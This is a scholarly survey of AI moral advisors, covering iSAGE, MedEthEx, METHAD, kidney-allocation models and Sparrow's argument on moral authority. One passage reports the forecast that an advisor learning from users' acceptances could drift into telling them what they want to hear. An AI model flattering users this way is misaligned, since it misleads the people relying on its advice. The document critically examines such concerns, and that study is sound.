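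Another objection is that moral judgment needs emotions, which the software lacks. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that emotions often stand in for calculations we have no time to make, and that a machine can make them. Emotions also draw our attention to morally relevant features of a situation, but they do it badly. For example, some people feel disgust at homosexuality without having noticed anything wrong with it. They admit that the machine can't replace the feeling of approval which, on Hume's view, is part of accepting any moral judgment. Advice alone also doesn't move anyone to act, so Giubilini and Savulescu suggest adding sensors that warn people about conditions such as low blood sugar, which one study of married couples linked to aggression.

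Their claim about attention is the weakest part of this reply. The advisor points out what matters by the user's stated standards, but a feeling can alert someone to what those standards leave out. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he sincerely believes this is wrong. Lang mentions Huck as an example of someone who acts well against his own better judgment. An advisor built on Huck's stated principles would have told him to turn Jim in.

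### Moral filters and who sets them

Giubilini and Savulescu would handle bad values with "moral filters", basic limits on the principles that the advisor accepts. For instance, it might refuse to advise anyone to kill or steal. A pool of moral experts would choose the filters, and experts could also prepare complete versions of the advisor for, say, Catholics or utilitarians. They argue that the filters don't depend on objective moral truths, because liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life on people who reject those values. They concede that killing or stealing is sometimes right, but think such cases are rare enough that the advisor would remain useful.

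Life-and-death dilemmas are rare for most people, but less so for a hospital doctor. A filter against advice to kill might stop the advisor from helping with Scanlon's case of a dying patient whose only effective painkiller will also end her life. *Artificial Moral Advisors: A New Perspective from Moral Psychology* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) adds that simple filters conflict with reasonable values. "Avoid racial discrimination" could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses, and "avoid all violence" could block advice to tackle an armed attacker. Choosing between the filter and the user's value means taking sides in ethics, which the design was supposed to leave to the user.

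Expertise probably does not entitle anyone to make that choice. An expert may know the arguments about assisted dying better than the rest of us and still have no right to decide which side an advisor may help. The comparison with liberal institutions counts against letting experts choose, since laws get much of their authority from legislatures that voters can replace and courts that hear appeals. By the same reasoning, the people who set the filters should publish the filters and the reasons for them, and give users a way to contest them, much as Daniels and Sabin require of health insurers.

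Erler and Müller worry that a company could program its advisor to steer users towards whatever suits the company or its business partners. They suggest an optional certificate, and add that the same pool of moral experts might help design the certification procedure, which would mean the experts helped write the test for their own filters. Lang considers excluding values that fall outside the range of present-day moral discussion. Such a rule in Huck's Missouri would have protected slavery and might well have excluded abolitionism.

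### Judging advice by the standards that produced it

The bootstrapping problem arises when we have to judge an improvement by the standards it relies on. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss it first for drugs that would alter people's moral dispositions. Someone who takes such a drug can assess the result only with the dispositions it has altered. A moral advisor is at least separate from its user, who can inspect its answers without looking into her own mind. But Giubilini and Savulescu admit that this doesn't solve the problem, because she still judges the answers by the criteria she gave it. They hope that surprising answers might make her question those criteria.

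Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, worries that a machine spectator could come to reflect our initial assumptions. He adds that even if it fully explained its judgments, we might be unable to tell whether the machine or our own conscience was better justified.

Liu and colleagues make a similar point using an ancient puzzle, the problem of the criterion. They argue that a user must already know what good moral advice is to tell it from bad, in which case she largely doesn't need the advisor. This goes too far, because plenty of people can check a sum they couldn't have done, and the woman can confirm that a farm meets her standards for keeping hens even if she couldn't have found it herself. The objection is much stronger against advice about which standards to have.

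### Values that shift

Liu and colleagues' main objection is that the advisor needs a stable set of values to work from, and people don't have one. How someone weighs harm against intention varies with how a case is framed, what they have experienced and what other people say. A single event, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, can change what a person cares about. A user could update her settings, but she may not notice that her values have changed until she has acted on outdated advice. She is also never free of bias, so there is no moment when she can enter her "true" values.

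One could reply that people are inconsistent and the advisor is there to help. Liu and colleagues answer that some of this variation is useful, because it lets people respond to what is new in a situation, and that no neutral standard shows which framing of a case is correct. Their argument seems right about close calls. In the restaurant example, shifting one weight by ten percentage points reversed the recommendation, and few people know their own values that precisely. The argument matters less in the cup example, because hardly any change in the woman's values would make her want the cup in the wrong bin.

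Liu and colleagues also argue that accepting or rejecting the advice is itself a moral judgment, open to the same biases that the advisor was meant to correct. In an example they borrow from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man is torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest, he has already half chosen the answer, because he knows what sort of priest he picked. People tend to accept claims that suit their politics and attack those that don't, and Liu and colleagues cite studies that found the same pattern with recommendations from AI. They predict that users would follow the advice they like and ignore the rest, which would reduce the advisor to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". If the system also learned from each acceptance and rejection, it could increasingly tell users what they want to hear. This is a forecast, however, and studies of whether people accept particular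 recommendations can't show that nobody would ever revise a principle after unwelcome advice.

### Advisors trained on a personal record

Giubilini and Savulescu later accepted much of this criticism. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), they fault their earlier design for relying on static values and propose a replacement called iSAGE. iSAGE is a language model that the user trains on her own writing, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires and perhaps records of her behaviour. It would infer her values from this material and track how they change.

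Their example is Alex, who cares about family and loyalty but has taken a job with long hours and a lot of travel. iSAGE scans her calendar and email, detects that she is visiting her parents less often, and suggests video calls before her next trips. It can also report that career has become a higher priority for her than family in the past year. Giubilini and colleagues imagine it reporting that the kind of person who made her past choices "would therefore likely make decision a instead of decision b".

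iSAGE's statement is weaker than the conditional it replaces, "If these are your principles, you ought to do x", because it contains no "ought" and only predicts what someone like Alex would do. If she has skipped visits all year, it may predict that she will skip the next one, but that is no reason to skip it. To turn her record into advice, the system has to treat some of her conduct as evidence of what she values and the rest as failure to live up to those values.

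Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An advisor can "drop anchor" and hold Alex to the values she began with, which means ignoring real changes of mind, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values she now claims, which means accepting every excuse. Lang's own advisor would keep two models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she hopes to become, and give the advice most likely to bring the two closer together. When she rejects its description of her, the description may be wrong, she may have changed, or she may be making excuses. The advisor would ask her questions to find out which, and would require a fuller explanation for a sudden, unmotivated change than for a minor one. This makes it similar to the Socratic advisors, which question users without recommending an answer. Oddly, Alex would also have to persuade software that she has changed her mind, although Lang gives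 it no power to overrule her.

Giubilini and colleagues state that their contribution is only theoretical, and they worry that an unflattering portrait could discourage people. An environmentalist who learns how far he falls short, for example, might give up altogether. Evidence from related tasks is mixed. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had language models, all now old, choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. People went against the majority choice in about 17% of their answers, while the models did so in between 0.2% and 6% and rarely chose to toss a coin. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to people overall, but didn't fully teach them when people are undecided. A model of one person's values would need to recognise when she is torn, or it would give her a firm answer in those cases.

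Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a larger trial on relationship advice. For five days, 992 people each talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot had a summary of a long questionnaire about their lives and personalities for one group, summaries of their earlier conversations for another, and neither for a control group. Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but they did not rate the personalised advice as more appropriate or useful, did not feel closer to the chatbot, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it in a test of over-reliance. The trial measured how people felt about the advice and whether they would take it, so it can't show whether the advice matched their values.

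After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less willing to take the advice than the control group, though the gap narrowed considerably over the week. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. But on the first day the second group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on, so it had no more information about its users than the control group's did. It differed only in its instructions to personalise, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that these may explain the result.

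## Advice computed from ethical principles in medicine

Medical ethics gives a machine advisor a more public starting point than a doctor's own values, which do little to justify a decision to a patient who doesn't share them. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles: do good for the patient (beneficence), avoid harming the patient (non-maleficence), respect the patient's autonomy, and distribute care fairly (justice). Each principle is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless a stronger one overrides it in the case at hand. The list doesn't determine which principle is stronger in a given case, so computing advice from it requires some way of settling conflicts.

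### MedEthEx and the refused dialysis

MedEthEx handles only dilemmas like the dialysis doctor's, where the choice is whether to accept a competent patient's refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that they had already written a utilitarian program, which recommended whatever action would probably bring the most net pleasure to everyone affected. They looked for another approach because such a rule could endorse killing one person to save five. They preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that we have several duties, any of which can give way to another. But Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, which they thought would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They wanted a program to learn how to resolve these conflicts from cases with agreed answers.

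The program scores each option on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the doctor believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if he doesn't. A fully autonomous refusal rests on enough understanding and is free enough of outside pressure and of such things as pain or irrational fear. So a competent patient can refuse without being fully autonomous, and the woman who did not believe she needed dialysis may be an example. Her doctor might score the options like this:

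| Option | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept, if her refusal is not fully autonomous | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Accept, if her refusal is fully autonomous | −2 | −2 | +2 |

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases in which a patient refuses treatment. The doctor should accept the refusal of a man who turns down a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The doctor should also accept when a patient with a virus turns down medicine that would only ease some symptoms, even though his reason is false rumours about its safety. The doctor should try again to persuade a man who refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer, and a man who refuses simple surgery on a large facial growth because he is resigned to life as an outcast.

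From these cases the program learned a rule for comparing two options. It prefers an option that meets at least one of these conditions:

1. It is ahead by at least 3 on autonomy.
2. It is behind by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.
3. It is ahead by at least 1 on harm and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.
4. It is ahead by at least 3 on benefit and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.

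If the woman's refusal is not fully autonomous, trying again is ahead by 4 points on harm and behind by 2 on autonomy. This meets condition 3, so the doctor should try again. If her refusal is fully autonomous, trying again is behind by 3 on autonomy and meets none of the conditions. Accepting her refusal is then ahead by 3 on autonomy and meets condition 1, so a one-point difference in autonomy changes the advice from trying again to accepting.

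Under the rule, the doctor should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two kinds of refusal make 18 possible cases. The doctor should accept the refusal in all nine cases where it is fully autonomous, and challenge it in seven of the other nine.

This gives the doctor reasons he can explain to his patient without mentioning the program. He is raising dialysis again because she may die without it and because he doesn't think she has understood her illness. She can reply that she does understand it, having watched her brother on dialysis. If he believes her, he changes the autonomy score, and the advice changes too.

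However, he still has to decide for himself whether her refusal is fully autonomous, which was already the hardest part of the case. The program would also keep recommending that he try again for as long as he thinks she doesn't understand, because trying again scores −1 on autonomy whether it is the first attempt or the fifth.

The answers in the training cases are also contestable. They came from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues describe as reflecting a general consensus. But many people would want a doctor to correct a false rumour about a medicine, even if the medicine only eases symptoms. If the ethicist had agreed, the program would have learned to challenge patients more often. Anderson and colleagues take the learned rule as support for Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. This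 support is weak because the program learned this distinction from answers they supplied, which allowed a patient to give up a small benefit but not to suffer a small harm.

### METHAD's map of a case

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) wanted to cover more of the issues that hospital ethics committees see, including consent in minors, advance directives and the withdrawal of treatment. Their program, METHAD, takes as input how much a treatment might lengthen or improve the patient's life, how likely this is, the risks, and how willing the patient is to take them. Its inputs also include the patient's capacity to decide and any advance directive. It returns a number from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly for it.

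METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections in which every node stands for something a person can name, such as the patient's capacity or the principle of autonomy. Suppose a patient has full capacity (value 1) and is an adult (value 1), and these facts feed into the autonomy node with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The weighted sum is 1.2, which an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function converts to about 0.77, keeping it between 0 and 1. The program then multiplies this value by another weight and passes the result to a node for following the patient's wishes. It repeats these steps until the numbers settle.

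A genetic algorithm sets the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose answers are closest to the ethicists' answers, then combines and slightly alters them to make the next generation. Meier and colleagues drew on 69 cases from published collections for the ethicists' answers. Where a book gave no solution, their institute's ethics team entered the decision that a committee would most likely reach. The researchers rejected court rulings as a source because what is legal isn't always ethical, and public surveys because real cases have too much detail.

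METHAD agreed with these answers in 92% of the cases it had trained on and 75% of those it hadn't. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were on the same side of 0.5, so a 0.55 agreed with an ethicist's 1.0, but a 0.45 disagreed with a 0.6. On new cases, agreement was 92% for refusals of treatment, 60% for requests for futile treatment, and lowest for mental health cases, at 27%, though there were only three of these.

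At first, when competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, METHAD's support for treating them against their will was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. An error of 0.6 would raise a score of 0.1, a firm no, to 0.7. In many of the training cases, a large gain in length of life went with treating the patient, and the program had not learned that autonomy can override this. Meier and colleagues corrected the error by adding variations of the cases in which autonomy was decisive. They could do this only because most ethicists agree about such refusals.

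METHAD can represent some things that MedEthEx can't. For example, dialysis can prolong a patient's life while making it less pleasant, and METHAD has a slider for how the patient ranks length of life against quality. MedEthEx's condition 3 puts no limit on benefit, so if the patient's refusal of dialysis isn't fully autonomous, MedEthEx would recommend trying again to persuade her, however miserable dialysis would make her. None of MedEthEx's training cases involved a treatment that made life worse.

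The dialysis patient's doctor wanted to know whether to have one more conversation, but METHAD only gives advice about carrying out treatments. It would presumably recommend against treating the patient, as it does in a similar example, which would not answer the doctor's question.

### The missing principle

Meier and colleagues left out the principle of justice because including it would have meant taking a side on what a fair distribution of health care is. Philosophers disagree about this, and countries' health systems reflect different answers, as their rules for allocating intensive care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Without this principle, METHAD considers one patient at a time, and its users must decide for themselves whether, for instance, a treatment costs too much.

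In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) reply that developers can't sidestep justice in this way, and that a program that omits it is unethical. This seems too strong for the dialysis case, where no other patient is waiting for the doctor's decision, but it is a fair criticism wherever patients compete. Suppose the committee with one intensive care bed enters both patients, and METHAD returns 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other. Each number indicates that treatment would be right for that patient. The numbers don't compare the patients' claims to the bed, but a tired committee might well treat them as a ranking.

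Rahimzadeh and colleagues do not oppose such software. They work on a system that helps committees decide who may use genetic data by comparing each request with machine-readable terms based on the data donors' consent. Every applicant gets the same review and can predict and appeal a refusal. This makes the procedure fairer, but it depends on someone having settled the terms beforehand, and hospitals have no comparable terms for most of their dilemmas.

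### Can a program do better than the committees it learned from?

Software can learn to spot lung cancer on scans better than radiologists because it can train on tumours that they missed but later tests revealed. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, point out that METHAD, by contrast, trains only on the kind of verdict it is supposed to improve, so at best it could match an ethics committee. METHAD might still help a clinic that has no committee, or no time to call one.

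They consider the reply that a program could combine the verdicts of many committees. If five committees are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But committees that share a textbook, a legal system and professional habits will also share mistakes, and combining their verdicts does not remove those.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also object that METHAD's training cases are fairly easy. Most people can see that a painful emergency operation is worth it if it will very probably save the patient's life. It is much less clear whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life, a question they raise about Charlie Gard. The trade-offs that ethicists accept in easy cases may not carry over to hard ones. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest training instead on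 a very large number of ordinary people's judgments about short, simple cases. This would give the program more to learn from, but the patterns it learned might still not extend to hard cases.

They are more hopeful about transparency. People often have strong moral intuitions without knowing what produced them. If METHAD shows how much weight it gave to autonomy and to benefit, a committee that disagrees has to work out why, and may find that it thinks benefit should count for more in this case. It can then give the family that reason. The program could also show which weights favour continuing a treatment and which favour stopping it. This seems to be the best use for METHAD, and it can help even when the recommendation is wrong, provided the committee is willing to look at the weights. The committee would learn very little from the final number alone, since an output of 0.5 could mean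 that strong considerations balance each other or that nothing in the case matters much.

Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022) see no need for METHAD. In *Algorithmic ethics*, they call it a classic example of "technical sweetness", a tool its makers built without first asking what good it would do.

### Asking people who should get the kidney

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) recount a transplant surgeon's story of being woken at 3 a.m. after a kidney donor died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney and no time to read their charts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to help people in his position but doubt that a program should start from general principles. They consider ideas like justice and autonomy too vague to program, and they see no agreed way to choose the principles or their weights.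 They would rather learn both from people's judgments about patients.

The researchers begin by asking members of the public, and eventually doctors and hospital administrators, which features of patients should and shouldn't influence who gets a kidney. They then tidy the list, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the result with new participants. In early surveys, the vast majority said race, gender, religion and wealth should not count. Almost all thought urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count. Most would also count smoking and alcohol or drug abuse, but participants were divided over criminal records and dependants.

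People are worse at saying how much each feature should matter, so researchers next ask them to choose between two patients at a time. With three features there are three basic conflicts, since any one feature can favour one patient while the other two favour the other. With ten features there are 511, even before varying the amounts, such as years of life or number of children. Researchers can therefore ask about only some of the conflicts, and machine learning has to predict the other answers. It also has to capture interactions between features. For instance, having five children may count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if he has a conviction for child abuse.

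The last step is to predict how people would choose if they were informed, clear-headed and impartial, which is a version of the ideal observer. Researchers would correct for ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how their choices change. They could correct for confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine features and seeing whether people weigh a feature differently when more are listed. They would correct for bias by hiding features such as race, then checking whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike still have different chances of getting a kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that they had not tested all of these corrections.

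The surgeon could then consult a model trained on hundreds of his own earlier choices and corrected in these ways. He could be more confident if its prediction matched his judgment, and would have a reason to stop and think, or to call someone, if it didn't. This use is modest and sensible, and it leaves him responsible for the choice. The model may also show which features drove its prediction, and these can correspond to reasons he could give.

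The most contestable step is deciding what counts as a bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they hold people only to standards they already accept, so race counts as a bias because nearly everyone surveyed rejects it. By the same test, counting past drinking against a patient is a value, because most people endorse it. But it could equally be a widely shared prejudice against drinkers, which the method would then build into the advice. Correcting for ignorance might help, but someone has to choose what to tell the participants. Information about how addiction develops could move their answers one way, and information about relapses after a transplant could move them the other. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from a reasonable sensitivity to context.

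Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose combining models of individuals into models of whole groups, and call the general method "artificial improved democracy". The name overstates the method's resemblance to democracy, in which voters can hear each other's arguments before they decide and can later remove the people who decided badly. A patient denied a kidney because of her drinking could find out from the model that it counted against her. But if she asked why it should, the only answer would be that most of the people surveyed thought so, or would have thought so with better information. People's judgments can also be combined in several ways, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg don't claim to know which is best.

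### Predicting what a patient would want

Many other proposals try to predict what a patient who can no longer decide would have chosen, rather than work out what would be right. A patient preference predictor would compare an unconscious patient with people of similar age, background and circumstances whose preferences are known, and later versions would also use health records and social media. Supporters point out that relatives often guess wrongly and find the choice very burdensome. Critics answer that people's preferences are unstable, that a statistical likeness to other patients is a poor substitute for a person's own decision, and that relatives may feel worse if the machine contradicts them. Researchers can test a predictor, unlike METHAD, by asking people what they would want while they can still answer. But an accurate prediction supports a decision only if the patient's probable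 wishes ought to settle it, and that is a moral assumption that the predictor can't be used to check.

### What 44 papers discussed and what they missed

*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the arguments for and against these tools. A search in September 2022 found 44 publications, 20 of them commentaries and only one based on empirical research. The publications discussed five tools, but researchers had built only one, METHAD, and had tried it only on hypothetical cases. In *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, Meier told Relias Media that the team had not set out to make a clinical product that would replace human decisions.

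The debate was mainly about autonomy, as one would expect when most of the tools predict patients' preferences. Supporters also hoped that software could bring ethical advice to small hospitals and family doctors, who have no ethicist to consult. Opponents worried that doctors would lose practice at handling hard cases, or that a hospital might adjust a tool to suit its budget.

Benzinger and colleagues were surprised that few papers discussed justice or whether anyone could understand how a tool reached its advice. They attribute the neglect of justice partly to its omission from METHAD. They were also surprised that the papers said almost nothing about how doctors and patients would use the advice, a central topic in research on software that helps with diagnosis. The papers mostly discussed what the machines would recommend, but the benefit to a doctor or committee depends at least as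 much on what they do with the recommendation.

There is also no agreed way to measure how good human ethics consultations are, and Benzinger and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to tell whether a machine improves on them. METHAD matched the ethicists 75% of the time, but nobody knows how often the ethicists were right.

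## Whether an advisor must itself be a moral agent

Robert Sparrow's *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) argues that a machine could agree with the best ethicists every time and still be unable to give the most valuable kind of moral advice. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life if the doctors do everything they can. Otherwise he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. He left no instructions. Adam downloads an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

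Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who lets a reliable mechanic decide how to fix his car. Nobody would call Brian shallow for not thinking harder about compound interest, and if the app gets it wrong, he can tell himself that he did the sensible thing. But if Adam later thinks he chose wrongly, his remorse will be about his own decision, however good the app was. Sparrow takes this contrast from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone could in principle do Brian's sums for him, but nobody else can settle a moral dilemma for the person who faces it.

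### The argument from moral authority

This shows only that the decision remains Adam's, which people who design moral advisors accept. Sparrow needs a further argument about the advice itself, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Advice about a concrete moral dilemma deserves weight, beyond any information it contains, only if the adviser has moral authority.
2. An adviser has moral authority only if she can "stand behind" her words.
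3. To do that, she needs a life that shows she understands what is at stake, and a face, body and voice that let others see whether she is serious.
4. Machines have neither.
5. So a machine's moral advice deserves no weight beyond the information it contains.

Adam may rightly listen to one person and ignore another who says the same sentence, because only the first has lived in a way that gives her something to say. Sparrow adds that a thought can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal when printed on a tea towel. He also holds that neither "wise" nor "foolish" can apply to machines, because we could never tell a wise machine from a foolish one.

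Sparrow's conclusion allows for more machine advice than his title suggests. He agrees that seeking moral advice is sometimes entirely appropriate, and adds that the advice people seek is often about facts. Adam might ask the doctors, for instance, what his father's quality of life would be if he survived. Explaining expected utility or virtue ethics to Adam may also help him. Sparrow thinks such theoretical advice often fails to move anyone, but he accepts that its value doesn't depend on its source, so a machine can advise Adam in the way a book can.

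### A book, a letter, a hypocrite and a friend

Suppose Adam reads a memoir by a woman who stopped her mother's treatment. He never sees her face, but he can judge how honest she is with herself from what she notices and admits. In Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022), the ethicist Nikolaj Møller makes this point against Sparrow, and adds the case of a paralysed army veteran who speaks through a synthetic voice. Premise 3 therefore can't require a face and a voice. Sparrow could drop that part and still require that an advisor has lived a life, as the memoirist and the veteran both have. But if text alone can show good judgment, it is harder to claim that we could never tell wise machine advice from foolish. For example, a chatbot that asks Adam what his father would have wanted does better than one that only counts the lives.

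Suppose Adam gets an unsigned letter. The writer reminds him that Zack paid for years of nursing for his own wife when the money could have saved many strangers, and asks whether such a man would want to die for three of them. Adam can check this against his memory and think about the question, so it hardly matters who wrote the letter. If the letter instead reads "I have been where you are, let him go", it is of almost no use to him, because he can't tell whether the writer has ever been in a similar position. Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, makes a similar point with Sparrow's own example of a tea towel. Someone might read a moral message on one, suspect that the maker only wanted to sell tea towels, and still decide after some thought to live by it.

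Zack himself is the hypocrite, because he didn't live by his utilitarianism. But that doesn't refute it. If his argument for saving the greater number was good when he published it, it is still good now that he is the one in the hospital bed. His conduct is still evidence of what he would want, and it suggests that his principle is harder to live by than he made it sound. If he had once assured Adam that a person can give up a parent for strangers and be at peace with it, Adam would have reason to doubt him.

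The friend is the best case for Sparrow. Suppose Ruth made the same choice about her own father two years ago. Sparrow thinks advice like hers is the most valuable kind, because it can show Adam what is at stake and how either choice might change his sense of himself. Part of what she offers is information, such as that she still thinks about her choice most mornings but doesn't regret it. A machine could pass on such reports from hundreds of people, which would better show how people usually feel afterwards. But Ruth knows Adam, and she will still be there next year if he regrets his choice. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* similarly suggests that social connection may matter a lot in dilemmas, and that people overrate the literal words of advice. Ruth could still be wrong, despite her experience. She may urge Adam to stop treatment because she needs to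 believe she was right to stop it herself.

Møller thinks an advisor needs good judgment but doesn't need authority. He imagines Henry, a devout Christian who judges Christian moral questions superbly but is so shy that only his family knows it. Anyone who learns about Henry from his family has reason to follow his advice. The example is convincing, but Møller still has to explain how we identify a good judge. He names two credentials: freedom from distorting influences such as racial bias, and relevant moral experience. He describes the second as learning by doing, which reintroduces much of what Sparrow wanted. In 2022 he thought no AI system had such credentials.

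Gogoshin also rewrites Adam's story to include Hal, an AI that has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his moral reactions. Adam has to decide quickly, he knows his father best, and Hal knows Adam best, so consulting Hal no longer seems foolish. But Hal provides a prediction about Adam, based on Adam's values and his father's, and its value depends more on accuracy than on authority. The prediction also doesn't establish whether Adam's likely choice is right.

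### Giving reasons and giving one's word

These cases suggest a test. Suppose Adam learned that the words of the advice had come together by chance. The question about Zack's wife would be as good as before, provided that Zack really did pay for her nursing, because it points to a reason that Adam can assess for himself. But "I have been where you are" would lose all its force, because that force depends on the person behind the words.

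People seem to separate an advisor's moral authority from the plausibility of its advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants received identical advice labelled as coming either from ChatGPT or from a human moral advisor. Those who followed it rated the source's moral authority and the advice's plausibility from 0 to 6. When the advice included an argument, ChatGPT scored lower than the human advisor on authority (2.79 against 3.19), but its advice scored higher on plausibility (4.31 against 3.79). The pattern was the same without an argument. These ratings are only impressions, and only from people who followed the advice.

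Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extend the argument from moral advice to everything a machine outputs. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire hasn't asserted it, because he doesn't understand that he ought to leave. Nor has a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things made an assertion. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine can't assert anything, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it outputs, and that its output gives us no reason to believe or do anything until a person vouches for it.

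Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from premises about respect. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners, which is a form of respect, and we owe respect to those who respect us. We owe language models no such respect, so they aren't cooperative speakers and, Almotahari argues, can't make assertions. Someone who thinks we might owe a chatbot respect could argue in reverse that it might be a cooperative speaker.

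Even if both arguments succeed, they do little to undermine advice that consists of reasons. Once Adam has understood and checked the point about Zack's wife, he can assert it himself and answer for it, whatever its source. The arguments are stronger against a bare recommendation, which gives him only a verdict. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person can infer from a reliable parrot's squawk that something red is nearby. They also accept that someone with a record of sound judgment may vouch for a machine after watching it prove reliable, without knowing how it works. A hospital could use an oracle on those terms if it had a good record, but a named person would have to vouch for it.

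The same goes for honesty. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, hold that an act is honest insofar as it gives someone reasons to trust the agent to cooperate. Trusting a person involves believing that she has a commitment and counting on her to meet it, which is more than relying on her as one relies on a shelf. They conclude that only systems it makes sense to treat as persons can be honest or dishonest. If a chatbot isn't such a system, its statement "Honestly, I would let him go" is neither, and Adam shouldn't take it as he would take it from Ruth.

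### Consciousness, indifference to truth and the halting problem

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), defines a moral agent as something accountable for its behaviour. Such an agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong, which includes grasping basic moral principles and recognising which facts make them apply. Himma thinks both capacities plausibly require consciousness, because praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. Semler, in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), disagrees, arguing that a being with no inner experience could in principle act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them. Semler notes that people brake and steer without being aware of every movement, and that there is nothing it feels like to believe that Switzerland is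 a country.

This dispute is mostly about whether we can hold a machine accountable for what it does. If Himma is right, it makes no sense for Adam to blame a chatbot for terrible advice, but the chatbot could still give excellent advice. Consciousness would affect the quality of the advice if, for example, nobody could judge how much pain matters without having felt any. We would then expect an unconscious advisor to make characteristic mistakes about suffering, which people could look for in its answers.

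Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, because the program produces text that looks true without any concern for whether it is. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whom Language Log quotes in a blog post about their paper, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Frankfurt's bullshitter may say nothing false, but he hides what he is up to. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit* objects that this concept doesn't fit something that isn't an agent. That seems right about the hiding, but a program can lack concern for truth without hiding anything.

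An advisor's indifference to truth matters more for some kinds of advice than for others. A thermometer is indifferent to truth too, and we judge it by its record of accuracy. If a chatbot tells Adam that his father has a 70% chance of waking up, he should ask the doctors. But if it gives him an argument, he can examine the argument himself. A student in a debating competition who drew her side by lot may not believe her own speech, and it could still contain the best argument he will hear. But if she could have argued the other side just as well, hearing her make a good case for stopping treatment gives Adam little evidence about which side has the better case. He should always ask a source like that for the opposing argument too.

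In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) bases his argument on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Passamonti concludes that machines which infer their moral principles from examples can't reason morally as humans do, since there is no guarantee that they will reach a decision in every case. His example is a military drone that might never choose between two actions.

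The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It rules out a single test that works for all programs, but engineers can still write particular programs that always stop. MedEthEx, for example, compares two options on three scores and then stops. The drone's designers could give it a deadline after which it holds fire. People also get stuck, as Adam did, and we still consider them moral agents. In any case, the argument concerns machines that have to act. If an advisor fails to reach an answer, Adam loses some time and still has to decide.

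### What makes a chatbot look like a moral agent

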